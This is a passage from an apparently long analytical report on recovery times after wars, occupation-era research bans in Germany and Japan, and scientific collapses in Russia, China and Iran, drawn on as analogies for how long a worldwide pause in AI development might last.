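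Like Waldinger's comparison of departments, these studies don't measure any loss that all the cities shared. A city's overall recovery can also hide lasting damage in parts of it. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic outcomes, decades after the war, in the parts of Tokyo that were firebombed.

German cities recovered more slowly. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2003) applied the same method to 103 larger cities, where the war had destroyed 40% of homes on average. It measured the shock mainly by housing loss, because death records included many prisoners of war, forced workers and refugees who were not residents.

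| Cities | Share of the relative loss made up | By |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 76% to 100% | 1960 |
| Japan | all | 1965 |
| West Germany | 42% | 1950 |
| West Germany | 52% | 1963 |
| East Germany | none detectable | 1964 |

Brakman and colleagues call the West German effect temporary because the cities were moving back towards their old shares. That is reasonable, but nearly half of the relative loss remained eighteen years after the war. Most of the recovery came by 1950, and the next thirteen years added only about ten percentage points.

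The contrast with the East probably reflects policy. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961, and its government explicitly aimed to restore the big cities. East Germany built 0.5 million, about a third as many per head, and preferred to put new housing and industry in new towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt. East Germany's railways and roads had also been built to connect western Germany with eastern Europe, and became much less useful when the border closed. Only 21 East German cities had usable data, so the estimate is imprecise.

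West German cities that qualified for more reconstruction money grew more slowly. Brakman and colleagues suspect that the formula for allocating the money explains this. It gave a lot of weight to a city's postwar population, and refugees had swollen the population of some cities that bombing had barely damaged.

### Vietnam and Laos

Japan and Germany were already industrial countries. A poor country might instead fall into a poverty trap, in which people have too little left after a war to save and invest, and so stay poor. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps after the heaviest bombing campaign in history. American aircraft used more than 7.6 million tons of bombs and other munitions there, over three times what the US Air Force had used in Europe and the Pacific in the Second World War.

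About 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets used in Vietnam fell on 10% of its 584 districts. Comparing these districts with the rest could mislead, because the Americans may have targeted places that were already poor. Miguel and Roland therefore used distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Fighting was heaviest near this border, which diplomats had drawn in 1954 as a Cold War compromise that had little to do with the local economy.

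With this method, going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, on a base of 41%. This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the plausible range runs from a 1.9-point reduction to a 3.5-point increase. Miguel and Roland also found no lasting damage to literacy, electricity supply or population density. Heavily bombed provinces appear to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew about one percentage point a year faster until 2002. Extra state investment in the early 1980s may have helped.

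In 2023 the same economists published *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, which fixed a mistake in converting map coordinates that had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. The mistake was serious because the study relies on distance from a line of latitude, but correcting it changed the estimates only modestly, and the main findings still held.

A comparison between districts cannot measure how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole. In 2005, price-adjusted income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but they call this speculative because the three countries differed in many other ways.

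Bombing can do lasting local damage. *Collateral Damage* (Riano and Valencia Caicedo, 2024) found that heavily bombed regions of Laos were still less developed almost fifty years after the American campaign there. GDP per head was 7.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in bombing. Economies generally recover more slowly when the danger outlasts the disaster, and unexploded bombs still make land in Laos unsafe to farm or build on. They are one likely reason Laos's bombed regions did worse than Vietnam's, but they cannot fully explain the difference, because Vietnam has unexploded bombs too.

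### The phoenix factor

The claim that losers of major wars catch up with their old growth path is older than any of these studies. *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) named it the phoenix factor. The paper tracked 32 cases of winners, losers and neutral countries. War had only a marginal effect on the power of winners and neutrals. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects had faded after 15 to 20 years. According to Miguel and Roland, this work found a return to pre-war growth trends under both capitalism and socialism.

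West Germany took between about 9 and 15 years from the end of the war to return to its pre-war trend, and Japan between 15 and 23. These dates fit the phoenix factor's claim of recovery in 15 to 20 years reasonably well, but they are hardly independent evidence for it, because the two countries are its most famous examples. The estimates also depend on the assumed pre-war trend. Changing it by two percentage points moved the recovery date by six years for West Germany and eight for Japan.

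Later research supports the claim mainly for rich countries. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries involved recovered their population losses. The most developed ones also recovered economically "like a 'phoenix'", but economic recovery was less uniform among the rest. AI development is concentrated in rich countries, so this limitation matters less here than for most purposes.

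A more serious problem is that the winners and neutrals were barely affected. The United States came out of the Second World War with its factories intact and much of the world's most advanced technology, which it was willing to sell to its former enemies. German and Japanese firms could return to trend partly because American firms had kept advancing. After a disaster that hit all the leading countries, the post-war record suggests that industry might still regain its old level in three to six years if most machinery survived, but it would have no such supplier to help it return to trend.

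## What happened to research that the occupying powers banned?

While most German and Japanese industry recovered, the Allies banned aircraft development and most nuclear work for about ten years in West Germany and seven in Japan. These bans are the closest historical match to a pause in a single technology, because they halted particular lines of research while most of the researchers survived. Both countries had a nuclear reactor within about five years of regaining the right to build one. They took much longer to catch up with the leading aircraft makers, and Japan has never regained its wartime position as a maker of complete aircraft.

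### Law No. 25 in Germany

The four occupying powers governed Germany through the Allied Control Council, which passed Law No. 25 on 29 April 1946. The law, *Control of Scientific Research* (Allied Control Council, 1946), treated applied and fundamental research very differently. Applied research included turning a scientific result into an industrial process, building a pilot plant and testing a prototype. The law banned it for anything military and in a list of fields that included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets, jets and ships. Work in a second list of fields needed written permission from the zone commander.

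Fundamental research, meaning the search for new knowledge, stayed legal unless it was mainly military or needed an installation that would be valuable for military work. A German physicist could therefore study the theory of the atomic nucleus but could hardly build a large reactor.

Every laboratory needed authorisation, had to register its staff, and had to submit a technical report every four months with enough data for an expert to check the results. Penalties ranged from prison to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death. The CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set of these reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948, so laboratories did file them.

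British officials thought they couldn't monitor all German research, so they wanted to control only the most dangerous fields. The law largely followed their approach, according to the historian Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*. One British official objected that weapons scientists would stay in practice by working on peaceful inventions and return to weapons work once the occupiers left. Stamm-Kuhlmann thinks he was nearly right. When the controls ended in 1955, many former weapons researchers returned to their old projects.

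The Allies relaxed their controls only gradually before then. West Germany got its own government in September 1949, but the occupation terms printed in the Federal Register (1949) kept military-related research and civil aviation under Allied control. Restrictions also covered some components that researchers needed. An agreement published by the UK Foreign Office (1951) required German firms to get a special licence to make all but the weaker, lower-frequency types of electronic valve.

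### Japan's aircraft and cyclotrons

Japan's aviation ban was stricter than Germany's because it also covered teaching and basic science. *SCAPIN-301* (1945), an order from the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, required the Japanese government to dissolve every aviation company and training body by the end of the year. After that, no Japanese citizen could own an aircraft, an engine or a working model, and nobody could teach or research aerodynamics. The ban lasted until Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952.

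The nuclear ban was looser at first. In September 1945 the occupation authorities banned only the large-scale separation of uranium-235, which can be used in bombs, and of other radioactive elements. The physicist Yoshio Nishina then got permission to do biological and medical research with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. But on 31 October Washington secretly ordered the occupation forces to seize all nuclear equipment and stop all work related to atomic energy. When the occupation authorities asked whether Nishina's permission still stood, the War Department told them to destroy the cyclotrons (Tanaka, 2013, *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*).

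On 24 November 1945, American army engineers began dismantling four of Japan's cyclotrons, two at the Riken research institute in Tokyo and one each at Kyoto and Osaka universities. Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, traces the order to the office of Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a staff member to "secure" the machines, and someone apparently took this to mean that they should be destroyed. American scientists protested loudly, and in December the Secretary of War apologised.

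The ban stayed in force, however. Because the orders were secret, occupation officials couldn't tell Japanese physicists what was forbidden and relied on them to restrain themselves. In August 1946 the American government proposed allowing basic nuclear physics, partly because Germany already allowed it. The other countries on the Far Eastern Commission, which set occupation policy, refused. In January 1947 the commission banned all Japanese research on atomic energy, "of either a fundamental or applied nature", in the words of a draft sent by Australia's Embassy in Washington (1947). This ban ended when the peace treaty took effect on 28 April 1952.

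### How long each field took to restart

The table gives one milestone for each field, to the nearest calendar year.

| Field | Ban | Milestone | Years since 1945 | Years since the ban ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German reactors | 1945–55 | first research reactor, 1957 | 12 | 2 |
| Japanese reactors | 1945–52 | first research reactor, 1957 | 12 | 5 |
| Japanese cyclotrons | 1945–52 | one as large as the biggest destroyed, 1957 | 12 | 5 |
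| West German aircraft | 1945–55 | series production of a German design, 1956 | 11 | 1 |
| Japanese aircraft | 1945–52 | first Japanese-designed jet since the war, 1958 | 13 | 6 |

These periods show how long research took to restart, and the ban accounts for only part of each. Neither Germany nor Japan had a working reactor in 1945, and both would have been short of money to build one even if the Allies had allowed it.

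West Germany's first reactor, at Garching near Munich, started up on 31 October 1957. Builders had finished it in less than a year, according to *40 Jahre Atom-Ei*, a history from FRM II, the reactor that replaced it. Japan's first reactor had started two months earlier. Japan's ban was stricter but ended three years sooner, and neither difference seems to have affected the date much. A likelier explanation for the timing is that both countries bought their first reactors from American companies, and the United States did not offer reactor technology widely until the mid-1950s.

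Countries without a ban give some idea of how long it delayed West Germany. Switzerland, like West Germany, started its first reactor in 1957, and both reactors were American. Sweden started its first in 1954 and France in 1948. These comparisons suggest a delay of zero to nine years. Zero is probably too low, because German physicists had far more experience than the Swiss and had come fairly close to a working reactor in spring 1945.

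Commercial nuclear power followed within a few years. Britain opened its first large nuclear power station in 1956. West Germany's first commercial plant, at Kahl, began operating in November 1960. The government was keen but energy companies were reluctant, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Harnessing the atom* (1960), which also gives the Kahl date. Japan's first commercial reactor started in mid-1966, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. West Germany and Japan eventually caught up. In 1974 West Germany started Biblis A, then the world's largest power reactor, and Japan was getting about 30% of its electricity from reactors before the Fukushima accident of 2011.

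### Japanese physics without its machines

Japanese physicists did some of their best work during the ban. In 1946 the theorist Sin-itirô Tomonaga started a weekly seminar on what was left of a bombed Tokyo campus that drew about thirty young researchers from across Japan. During the war, Tomonaga had worked out a new way of combining quantum theory with relativity. The group used it to remove the infinities that had made calculations about electrons and light meaningless. Tomonaga shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in physics for this work with two Americans who had independently solved the same problem.

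The group managed this while largely cut off from foreign science. As Low describes, Japanese citizens could not send mail abroad until May 1948 or import Western science books until 1949, and physicists depended on foreign colleagues to donate old journals. But the most important early test of the group's theory was whether it could explain a small shift in the energy levels of hydrogen, which American physicists had measured in 1947. If the ban had covered the whole world, Tomonaga's group would not have had that measurement to explain.

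Experimental physics did much worse. Nishina spent the post-war years trying to keep Riken running, and its successor survived by making penicillin. Other leading physicists went to the United States once travel became easier in 1949. Ryôkichi Sagane, one of Nishina's former colleagues, stayed there for more than five years.

Riken's successor began building a small cyclotron in 1951, before the ban had formally ended. The American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, persuaded the occupation authorities to allow it by pointing out that Riken still had a spare magnet. The machine was ready in 1952 but was much weaker than the largest cyclotron the Americans had destroyed. Japan did not have another of that size until 1957, when a new joint institute in Tokyo completed a 63-inch one.

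Construction took up only part of the five years between the end of the ban and the new machine. Money was scarce, and Japanese researchers often had to make their own instruments. When Seishi Kikuchi, later the institute's first director, visited Cornell University, he found American firms competing to supply such instruments, and he concluded that Japan would have to improve many related industries before it could match Cornell. The public also had doubts. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing crew. The council of the town chosen for the institute voted 11 to 10 against it, but construction went ahead.

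By then, American physicists had more powerful accelerators. Riken had completed its large cyclotron in 1944, about five years after Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley built one of similar size. In 1948, Berkeley first produced mesons, short-lived particles that physicists had previously found only in cosmic rays. Japan had no accelerator powerful enough to do so until December 1961. By this rough measure, Japan's lag grew by about eight years, from five to thirteen, after a ban of six and a half years. Not all of the increase was due to the ban, since American spending on physics soared after the war and Japan would have struggled to keep pace anyway.

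### Aircraft engineers

Japan's aircraft engineers had to find other work. Many joined the then-small car industry and brought wartime technology with them, according to The Japan Times' *Carmakers owe success to warplanes* (2005). Others went to the railways' research institute and worked on the Shinkansen, the first high-speed train, according to Physics Today's *From planes to trains*. The aircraft designer Hideo Itokawa had defined himself by his work on aircraft. *The End of the War and the San Francisco Peace Accord*, a history from Japan's space agency, JAXA, quotes him as feeling that "my very existence had become zero". He studied the acoustics of violins and developed medical electronics.

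When the ban ended in 1952, many of these engineers rushed back to the aircraft industry. The industry restarted by repairing American military aircraft and then built American fighters under licence, beginning with the F-86, according to Japan Aerospace's *The history of aerospace in Japan*. Japan had flown its first jet on 7 August 1945, eight days before it announced its surrender, and did not fly another of its own design until January 1958.

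Japan did not regain its position in the aircraft market after the ban, though it may have regained its engineering skill. Japan Aerospace, an industry source, describes the technology as fully reacquired. Japan built about 28,000 aircraft in 1944. Its first post-war airliner, the YS-11, flew in 1962, and its makers built only 182. It used British propeller engines at a time when American and British jets were already carrying passengers. Jiro Horikoshi, who had designed the wartime Zero fighter, worked on its early design, so a lack of expertise was probably not the main problem. During the ban, foreign manufacturers had learned to build jets and won the airlines as customers. Mitsubishi tried again with a regional jet but cancelled it in 2023.

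In the 1950s Itokawa led a small group at the University of Tokyo into rocketry instead of trying to catch up in aircraft. Rocketry was a younger field, so Japan had less ground to make up. In 1970 Japan became the fourth country to launch a satellite with its own rocket.

German aircraft makers restarted sooner after their ban ended, partly because some had kept working abroad. Dornier developed a light aircraft in Spain during the ban, and a closely related model went into production in West Germany in 1956. In East Germany, a team that had spent years working in the Soviet Union designed a jet airliner that flew in 1958. It found no buyers, and East Germany closed its aircraft industry in 1961. West Germany caught up in large airliners only as a partner in Airbus, whose first aircraft flew in 1972, seventeen years after the ban ended.

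### The same technologies elsewhere

German and Japanese engineers returned to fields that had advanced rapidly without them, and German specialists had contributed to those advances. Allied teams followed the armies into Germany and copied documents from factories, laboratories and mines. According to *Science as Reparations* (Edelstein, 1948), the United States obtained copies of every German patent and made them available to its own firms. Edelstein, who had advised the American government on reparations, described an increasingly sharp contest with the Soviet Union to recruit German scientists. He thought most of those who went to the United States were not eminent enough to justify overlooking their political pasts.

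Later events make that judgement look too harsh, at least for rockets. Wernher von Braun's team, which had built the V-2 missile for the Nazi government, later designed the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. German wind-tunnel data on swept wings also helped American engineers design the F-86 fighter, which Japanese firms later built under licence. The ban delayed work on jets and rockets in Germany, but moving German specialists abroad probably sped up some of that work in other countries.

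The post-war bans are an unreliable guide to how long a worldwide halt in AI would last, because foreign suppliers helped the banned countries restart, while foreign competitors kept improving and made the lead harder to regain. After a worldwide halt, AI developers would have no outside suppliers or competitors. They would mainly need to rebuild their equipment and reassemble their teams. Japanese accelerator physicists took about five years to do this after the ban, with American help but in a poor country.

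The small group of theorists in the Tokyo seminar kept up with the best in the world for several years without large machines, and alignment researchers who work mainly with mathematics might do the same during a halt in AI. But theorists working on capabilities could also continue. Any better training methods they devised would be ready to use when the computers came back, so capabilities would be set back by less time than the halt lasted.

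## How long did science stay down after upheaval in the Soviet Union, China and Iran?

Russia, China and Iran each lost much of their research for political and economic reasons, though most of their laboratories survived. Russian research ran out of money after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution halted most Chinese research between 1966 and 1976, and Iran's new rulers closed the universities after the 1979 revolution. Iran took about sixteen years to regain its earlier output of scientific papers, and Russia's output stagnated for about twenty. China started publishing again almost immediately but needed roughly forty more years to reach the research frontier.

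### Russia after 1991

The Soviet Union had one of the largest research systems in the world, and the central budget supplied about 97% of its funding in the late 1980s, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002) in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*. During the 1990s, federal spending on civilian science fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level, and spending from all sources fell to about a third. State spending on civilian science dropped from 1.03% of gross national product in 1991 to 0.28% in 1998, when GNP was also much smaller. Institute directors almost stopped buying equipment so that they could keep paying salaries, which were still among the lowest in the economy.

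Measured by staff numbers, Russian science has not recovered in the thirty years since the Soviet Union dissolved. By 1998 Russian research organisations employed only 44% as many people as in 1990, and that figure overstates how many still worked there, because many scientists remained officially employed while earning their living elsewhere. Russia had 992,000 researchers when the Soviet Union dissolved, according to The Moscow Times (2023). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that uses Russian university data, gives 518,700 for 1995. *Science. Technology. Innovation* (Ditkovsky, Fridlyanova and colleagues, 2024) gives official figures of about 426,000 for 2000 and 341,000 for 2022.

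Most of those who left Russian science stayed in the country. Estimates of how many researchers emigrated between 1993 and 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000, but Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten scientists took other work in Russia for each one who went abroad. Emigration still did more damage than the numbers suggest, because the earliest to leave were often the best known. Ganguli (2014) estimated from the 2000 US census that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers had moved to the United States. Fewer young people also entered research, and the share of Russian researchers in their thirties fell from 24% in 1994 to 18% in 1998.

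Despite all this, the number of papers held up surprisingly well. The exact size of the initial fall is unclear, because Soviet authors had given their country as the USSR and journal databases took a couple of years to switch to "Russia". After that, Russian scientists published roughly 30,000 papers a year for two decades, with less than half the old workforce.

One reason is that about three-quarters of Soviet research and development was related to defence, and weapons engineers publish little. The Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, lost only 6.5% of its researchers by 1993, while industrial research lost 31%. Foreign donors were also paying for about half of Russia's basic science in 1995, as estimated by the head of the country's main research foundation. And Russian scientists could now write freely to Western colleagues and journals, which probably brought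 some work into the databases that would not have appeared there before.

### Did Russian science recover in 2006?

Russia was publishing about as many scientific papers in 2010 and 2011 as it had during the fifteen years of stagnation that, by the usual account, ended in 2006. *Reform of Russian Science as a Reason for Scientometrics Research Growth*, by Guskov, also dates the recovery to 2006, but reports 30,000 to 34,000 papers a year during the stagnation and 32,000 to 33,000 in 2010 and 2011. The date marks a change of policy, because 2006 was when the government started linking scientists' pay to their publications.

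*Publication Activity of Russian Researches in Leading International Scientific Journals* (Kotsemir, 2012) gives yearly counts that lead to the same conclusion. They come from the same database, Web of Science, but are slightly lower. Russian scientists published 28,665 papers in 2001, 27,462 in 2006 (the lowest figure of the decade) and 28,573 in 2011. World output grew by about 40% over those ten years, so Russia's share fell from 2.97% to 2.12%. If Russia had kept its share, it would have published about 40,000 papers in 2011.

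Observers at the time saw no recovery either. *Russian science in a state of 'decline'* (Banks, 2010) describes a report by the data company Thomson Reuters that found "little sign of a solution" to the problems of Russia's research base. Between 2006 and 2012 the government roughly quadrupled its research budget, before adjusting for inflation, but the extra money had almost no visible effect on the number of papers in that period.

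Rubvalter and Libkind (2021), in *Bibliometric Analysis of the Situation in Russian Science*, found that Russia's share of the world's papers fell from 1993 to 2012 and then began to rise, but was still below its 1993 level in 2018. In May 2012, Vladimir Putin had ordered that the share reach 2.44% by 2015, and a programme for selected universities followed.

Some of the growth after 2012 was an artefact of that target. *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science* (Moed, Markusova and Akoev, 2018) found that the number of Russian journal articles in Web of Science grew 6.4% a year between 2012 and 2016, while the number of conference papers, which are usually easier to publish, grew 40.2% a year. Growth in journal articles looked twice as fast in Scopus, a rival database, partly because Scopus was indexing far more Russian-language articles. Scopus later dropped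 424 journals, mostly over concerns about their publishing practices, which removed almost 5,000 papers from Russia's total for 2016. The study still found rapid growth without those papers.

Russian science stagnated for about twenty years rather than fifteen. Measured by papers, it returned to its earlier level in the early 2010s, but it never caught up with its earlier trend. Research spending in 2019 was about 61% of its 1989 level after inflation. The number of papers has fallen again since the invasion of Ukraine, by 24% between 2021 and 2024 according to UNITED24 Media.

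### Russian microelectronics

Chipmaking fared worse than basic science. The Soviet Union had built its chip industry around Zelenograd, a town near Moscow, and relied heavily on copying Western designs. Western analysts usually estimated that the industry was five to ten years behind. After 1991 the chip plants lost most of their military orders. They also lost their civilian customers, because Soviet makers of televisions and computers could not compete with imports. The plants survived partly by exporting simple chips for watches and calculators.

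Mikron, the leading plant, modernised in the late 2000s with technology it licensed from the European firm STMicroelectronics. By 2012 it could make chips of the 90-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean finer and more powerful chips), about eight years after Intel had introduced them. A decade later the leading manufacturers had reached 5 nanometres, but 90 was still roughly the best Mikron could make in quantity, so its lag had grown to about eighteen years.

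Russia could buy foreign equipment for most of this time and had plenty of good physicists. But each generation of chips needs new and more expensive machines, and a plant that can't sell enough chips can't pay for them. Paper counts don't measure this kind of loss, though it would matter more for AI than a drop in papers.

### Emergency grants to Soviet scientists

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to science in the former Soviet Union. Within months his foundation was handing out grants of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist there. Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, so anyone with three papers in leading journals since 1988 could get a grant by applying and signing a few declarations, including a promise to spend most of 1993 on research.

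*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used this rule to measure what the grants achieved, by comparing scientists who had just qualified with those who had just missed. For example, a physicist with one paper from 1988 and two from 1992 qualified, but a colleague with the same record except that the first paper was from 1987 did not, although the two were probably similar. If those who just qualified did better afterwards, the grant is the most likely reason.

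Many scientists who qualified for a grant never applied, so meeting the eligibility rule raised the chance of getting one by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore scaled up the difference between scientists who qualified and those who didn't to estimate the effect of a grant on those who received one.

Scientists who just missed the cutoff for a Soros grant published 3.5 papers on average between 1994 and 2002, and a grant added 4.8 more. Only half of them were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. Ganguli roughly calculated that each additional paper cost Soros about $100.

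The exact sizes are uncertain, because scaling up from 15 percentage points also magnifies any error nearly sevenfold. Ganguli's other method skips this step and compares everyone who just qualified with everyone who just missed. Those who qualified published about 20% more a year, which is a lower bound on the grants' effect because many of them got no money. The journal version, Ganguli (2017), covers more than 28,000 recipients and again finds that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff, with long-lasting effects.

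The grants helped most outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living. In Moscow they had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science, but they made those who did less likely to emigrate.

This is the most encouraging evidence so far for alignment research in an involuntary pause. Alignment is a small field that already depends partly on donors, and a year's pay at the right moment might keep many of its researchers from leaving the field for good. But $500 was worth a year's salary only because the Western economy was intact and the rouble had collapsed. If a disaster hit every rich country, there might be no donor like Soros, and dollars would not help much if researchers needed food or computing time that nobody was selling.

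### China's return from almost nothing

The Cultural Revolution was Mao's campaign against supposed enemies of communism in the party and in Chinese culture. Universities stopped teaching, and officials sent scientists and engineers to work in factories and on farms. In *The growth of chinese scientific research, 1973–84*, Davidson Frame and Narin (1987) searched the 2,300 most central journals in the Science Citation Index and found only one Chinese paper from 1973.

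That figure exaggerates the collapse a little. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970, and in the early 1970s a military project discovered the malaria drug artemisinin. None of this work appeared in foreign journals at the time, so the count reflects isolation as well as lost research. Most ordinary civilian science did stop, even though the economy kept growing at around 7% a year by official figures. China could have afforded to keep its scientists working, but its leaders did not want them doing research.

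After the leadership changed in 1976, publication recovered very fast. Chinese scientists published 932 papers in the same group of journals in 1982, which amounts to nearly ten doublings in nine years. No established scientific country has come close to that rate. The count then levelled off at about 1,000 in 1983 and 1984.

Publications grew quickly at first because they started from almost zero. Scientists who had trained before 1966 returned to their institutes, and a few hundred of them writing one or two papers each was enough to multiply the national total many times. Further growth needed new scientists, and China had trained hardly any for a decade. Universities did not resume competitive entrance examinations until 1977. Between 1995 and 2000, the age distribution of scientists publishing in China still had a gap for the generation that would have trained during that decade.

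The table shows how much further China had to go. The counts come from different databases, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

| Year | Chinese papers | China's share of world papers | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1 | almost 0% | not counted |
| 1982 | 932 | well under 1% | not counted |
| 2001 | 44,575 | 4.6% | 31.5% |
| 2011 | 184,029 | 13.6% | 27.1% |
| 2022 | 999,318 | 27.6% | 17.3% |

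The figures for 1973 and 1982 come from Davidson Frame and Narin, those for 2001 and 2011 from Kotsemir, and those for 2022 from Ditkovsky and colleagues.

In 1982, after six years of very fast growth, China was still a minor scientific country. This was catch-up growth, which can continue for decades without producing anything new to the world. China overtook Russia in papers published per year in 1997, according to the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, quoted in The Moscow Times. It was second to the United States in 2011 and well ahead of it by 2022.

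China now also publishes more than the United States in the most-cited journals, which is better evidence than paper counts that it has reached the frontier. Xie and Freeman argue in *Bigger Than You Thought* that standard counts understate China's advance to the forefront, because they leave out papers in Chinese-language journals and papers by Chinese researchers working abroad. The 2010s are a reasonable date for China's arrival at the frontier of science as a whole, though it arrived earlier in some fields, such as materials science, and has still not arrived in advanced chipmaking.

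That is about forty years after the end of the Cultural Revolution, but not all of it was recovery, because China was not at the frontier in 1966 and spent most of those years advancing beyond its earlier position. Nobody can say how much sooner it would have got there without the Cultural Revolution. The upheaval may have delayed China by ten years, or more if the lost generation of students counts, but it also discredited Mao's policies and helped bring in the reformers who opened the country to foreign science after 1978, an opening that might otherwise have come later.

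### Iran's lost seventeen years

Iranian science was small but growing quickly before the revolution. Scopus lists 518 articles and reviews from Iran in 1978, twice as many as from South Korea (Roohi, 2025, *Iran's Great Scientific Divergence*). The new government closed every university from 1980 to 1983 to rid them of Western and secular influence. Purges and emigration cut the number of university teachers from 16,877 in 1979–80 to 9,042 in 1982–83, a loss of 46%. Iraq also invaded in September 1980, starting a war that lasted until 1988.

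Iran's output of scientific papers fell by three-quarters, to 122 in 1984. It did not pass its 1978 level until 1995, twelve years after the universities reopened and seven years after the war with Iraq ended. Roohi can't separate the effects of the purges, the war and the country's isolation, because they overlapped for most of the 1980s.

Iran's scientific output then grew by 17% a year, from about 2,500 papers in 2000 to 80,000 in 2022. Kotsemir, using a different database, found that it grew 11.5-fold between 2001 and 2011, the fastest growth of any country in the study.

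Iran is therefore a good example of how a delay can shrink. Its output grew 13.1% a year between 1970 and 1978. The next table shows when Iran would have reached three levels of output at that rate, and when it actually did.

| Papers a year | Year on the old trend | Actual year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 518 | 1978 | 1995 | 17 years |
| 2,500 | 1991 | 2000 | 9 years |
| 80,000 | 2019 | 2022 | 3 years |

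The last row is speculative because it extends eight years of growth across four decades, and few countries keep up 13% for that long. If growth without the revolution had averaged 10%, Iran would have published only about 34,000 papers in 2022, and its actual output would have passed the projected output long ago. Still, most of the seventeen-year delay seems to have disappeared from the yearly counts.

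Quality recovered more slowly. Iranian papers had roughly caught up with the world average in citations by 2020, but South Korean and Taiwanese papers are cited about 20% more than average. Roohi attributes the gap to isolation, sanctions, and promotion rules that rewarded scientists for the number of papers they wrote.

### Are 551,000 Iranian papers missing?

Roohi's best-known figure is an estimate that Iran had lost about 551,000 papers by 2024. It comes from synthetic control, a method that economists use when a shock hits a single country and there is no obvious country to compare it with. The researcher builds an artificial comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected countries, such as 50% Turkey, 30% Greece and 20% Taiwan. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 100%. A computer picks the ones that make the mix most like the affected country before the shock. The output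 of the mix after the shock is then an estimate of what would have happened without it:

missing papers in a year = (*w*₁ × papers from country 1 + *w*₂ × papers from country 2 + …) − papers from Iran

The method works well if the mix closely matched the affected country for a long time before the upheaval, and if nothing unusual happened to the countries in the mix afterwards. Using several countries reduces the effect of unusual events in any one of them, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

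Roohi matched countries to Iran on income per head, university enrolment, government spending and openness to trade. The matching resulted in a weight of 100% for South Korea, so "synthetic Iran" is just South Korea, and the 551,000 missing papers are South Korea's total minus Iran's.

Relying on South Korea's growth is a serious weakness of the estimate. South Korea went from 260 papers in 1978 to more than 100,000 a year, one of the greatest successes in science policy. It now spends nearly 5% of its GDP on research, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026). There is no particular reason to think that Iran would have done the same if the Shah had stayed in power, and as an oil exporter it might well have felt less need to do so. Roohi calls the estimate conservative because South Korea started with half as many papers as Iran. Scaling South Korea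 up to Iran's 1978 level raises the estimate to 1.85 million, but this relies even more heavily on South Korea's exceptional growth.

Comparing Iran with a different country is one way to test the estimate. Taiwan published about 550 papers in 1978 and Turkey about 470 in 1979, so both were closer to Iran's output than South Korea was. By Roohi's own figures, Taiwan published about 600,000 papers between 1996 and 2024 and Iran about 750,000, which gives Iran a surplus when Taiwan is the comparison. But Taiwan has far fewer people, so its total is easier for Iran to exceed.

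Turkey is a fairer comparison, since its population is about the same size as Iran's. In Kotsemir's data, Turkey published almost four times as many papers as Iran in 2001 but only 8% more in 2011. Iran published about 80,000 papers in its peak year, 2022, well above Turkey's roughly 60,000 in 2024. On this comparison, Iran was far behind for about thirty years and then caught up. It still lost papers over those years, but many fewer than 551,000.

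Researchers normally check a synthetic control by leaving out the most heavily weighted country, or by running the method on countries that had no shock to see whether it finds false effects. Roohi reports neither check, and some of the other numbers look wrong. For example, Roohi writes that growth of 13.1% a year would have given Iran over 1.2 million papers a year by 2024, but 518 papers growing at that rate for 46 years comes to about 149,000. The part of the study worth relying on is the count of papers, which fell from 518 to 122 and then took seventeen years to return to its earlier level, because it doesn't depend on the synthetic control or the growth projection.

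### Why the three recoveries differed

| | Russia after 1991 | China, 1966–76 | Iran after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 56% of research staff gone by 1998 | most stopped research but stayed in the country | 46% of university teachers gone by 1982–83 |
| Money | federal spending on civilian science down by about 80% | economy kept growing | war took priority until 1988 |
| Contact with foreign science | much easier than before | almost none until the 1970s | little, and sanctions later |
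| State policy | weak support until 2006, publication targets from 2012 | hostile until 1976, then strongly in favour | universities closed until 1983, rapid expansion from the late 1990s |
| Papers | flat for about 20 years | almost none by 1973, fast growth after 1976 | down 76% by 1984, old level passed in 1995 |

How far science fell in these countries is a poor guide to how long it stayed down. Chinese science fell furthest but restarted fastest, because most of its older scientists were still there and needed little more than permission to work. Russia's output of papers hardly fell, but it stayed flat for two decades as scientists aged and few young ones replaced them. Scientists whom the state sent to farms can return to research after ten years, but those who went into banking or moved to California usually don't return after that long.

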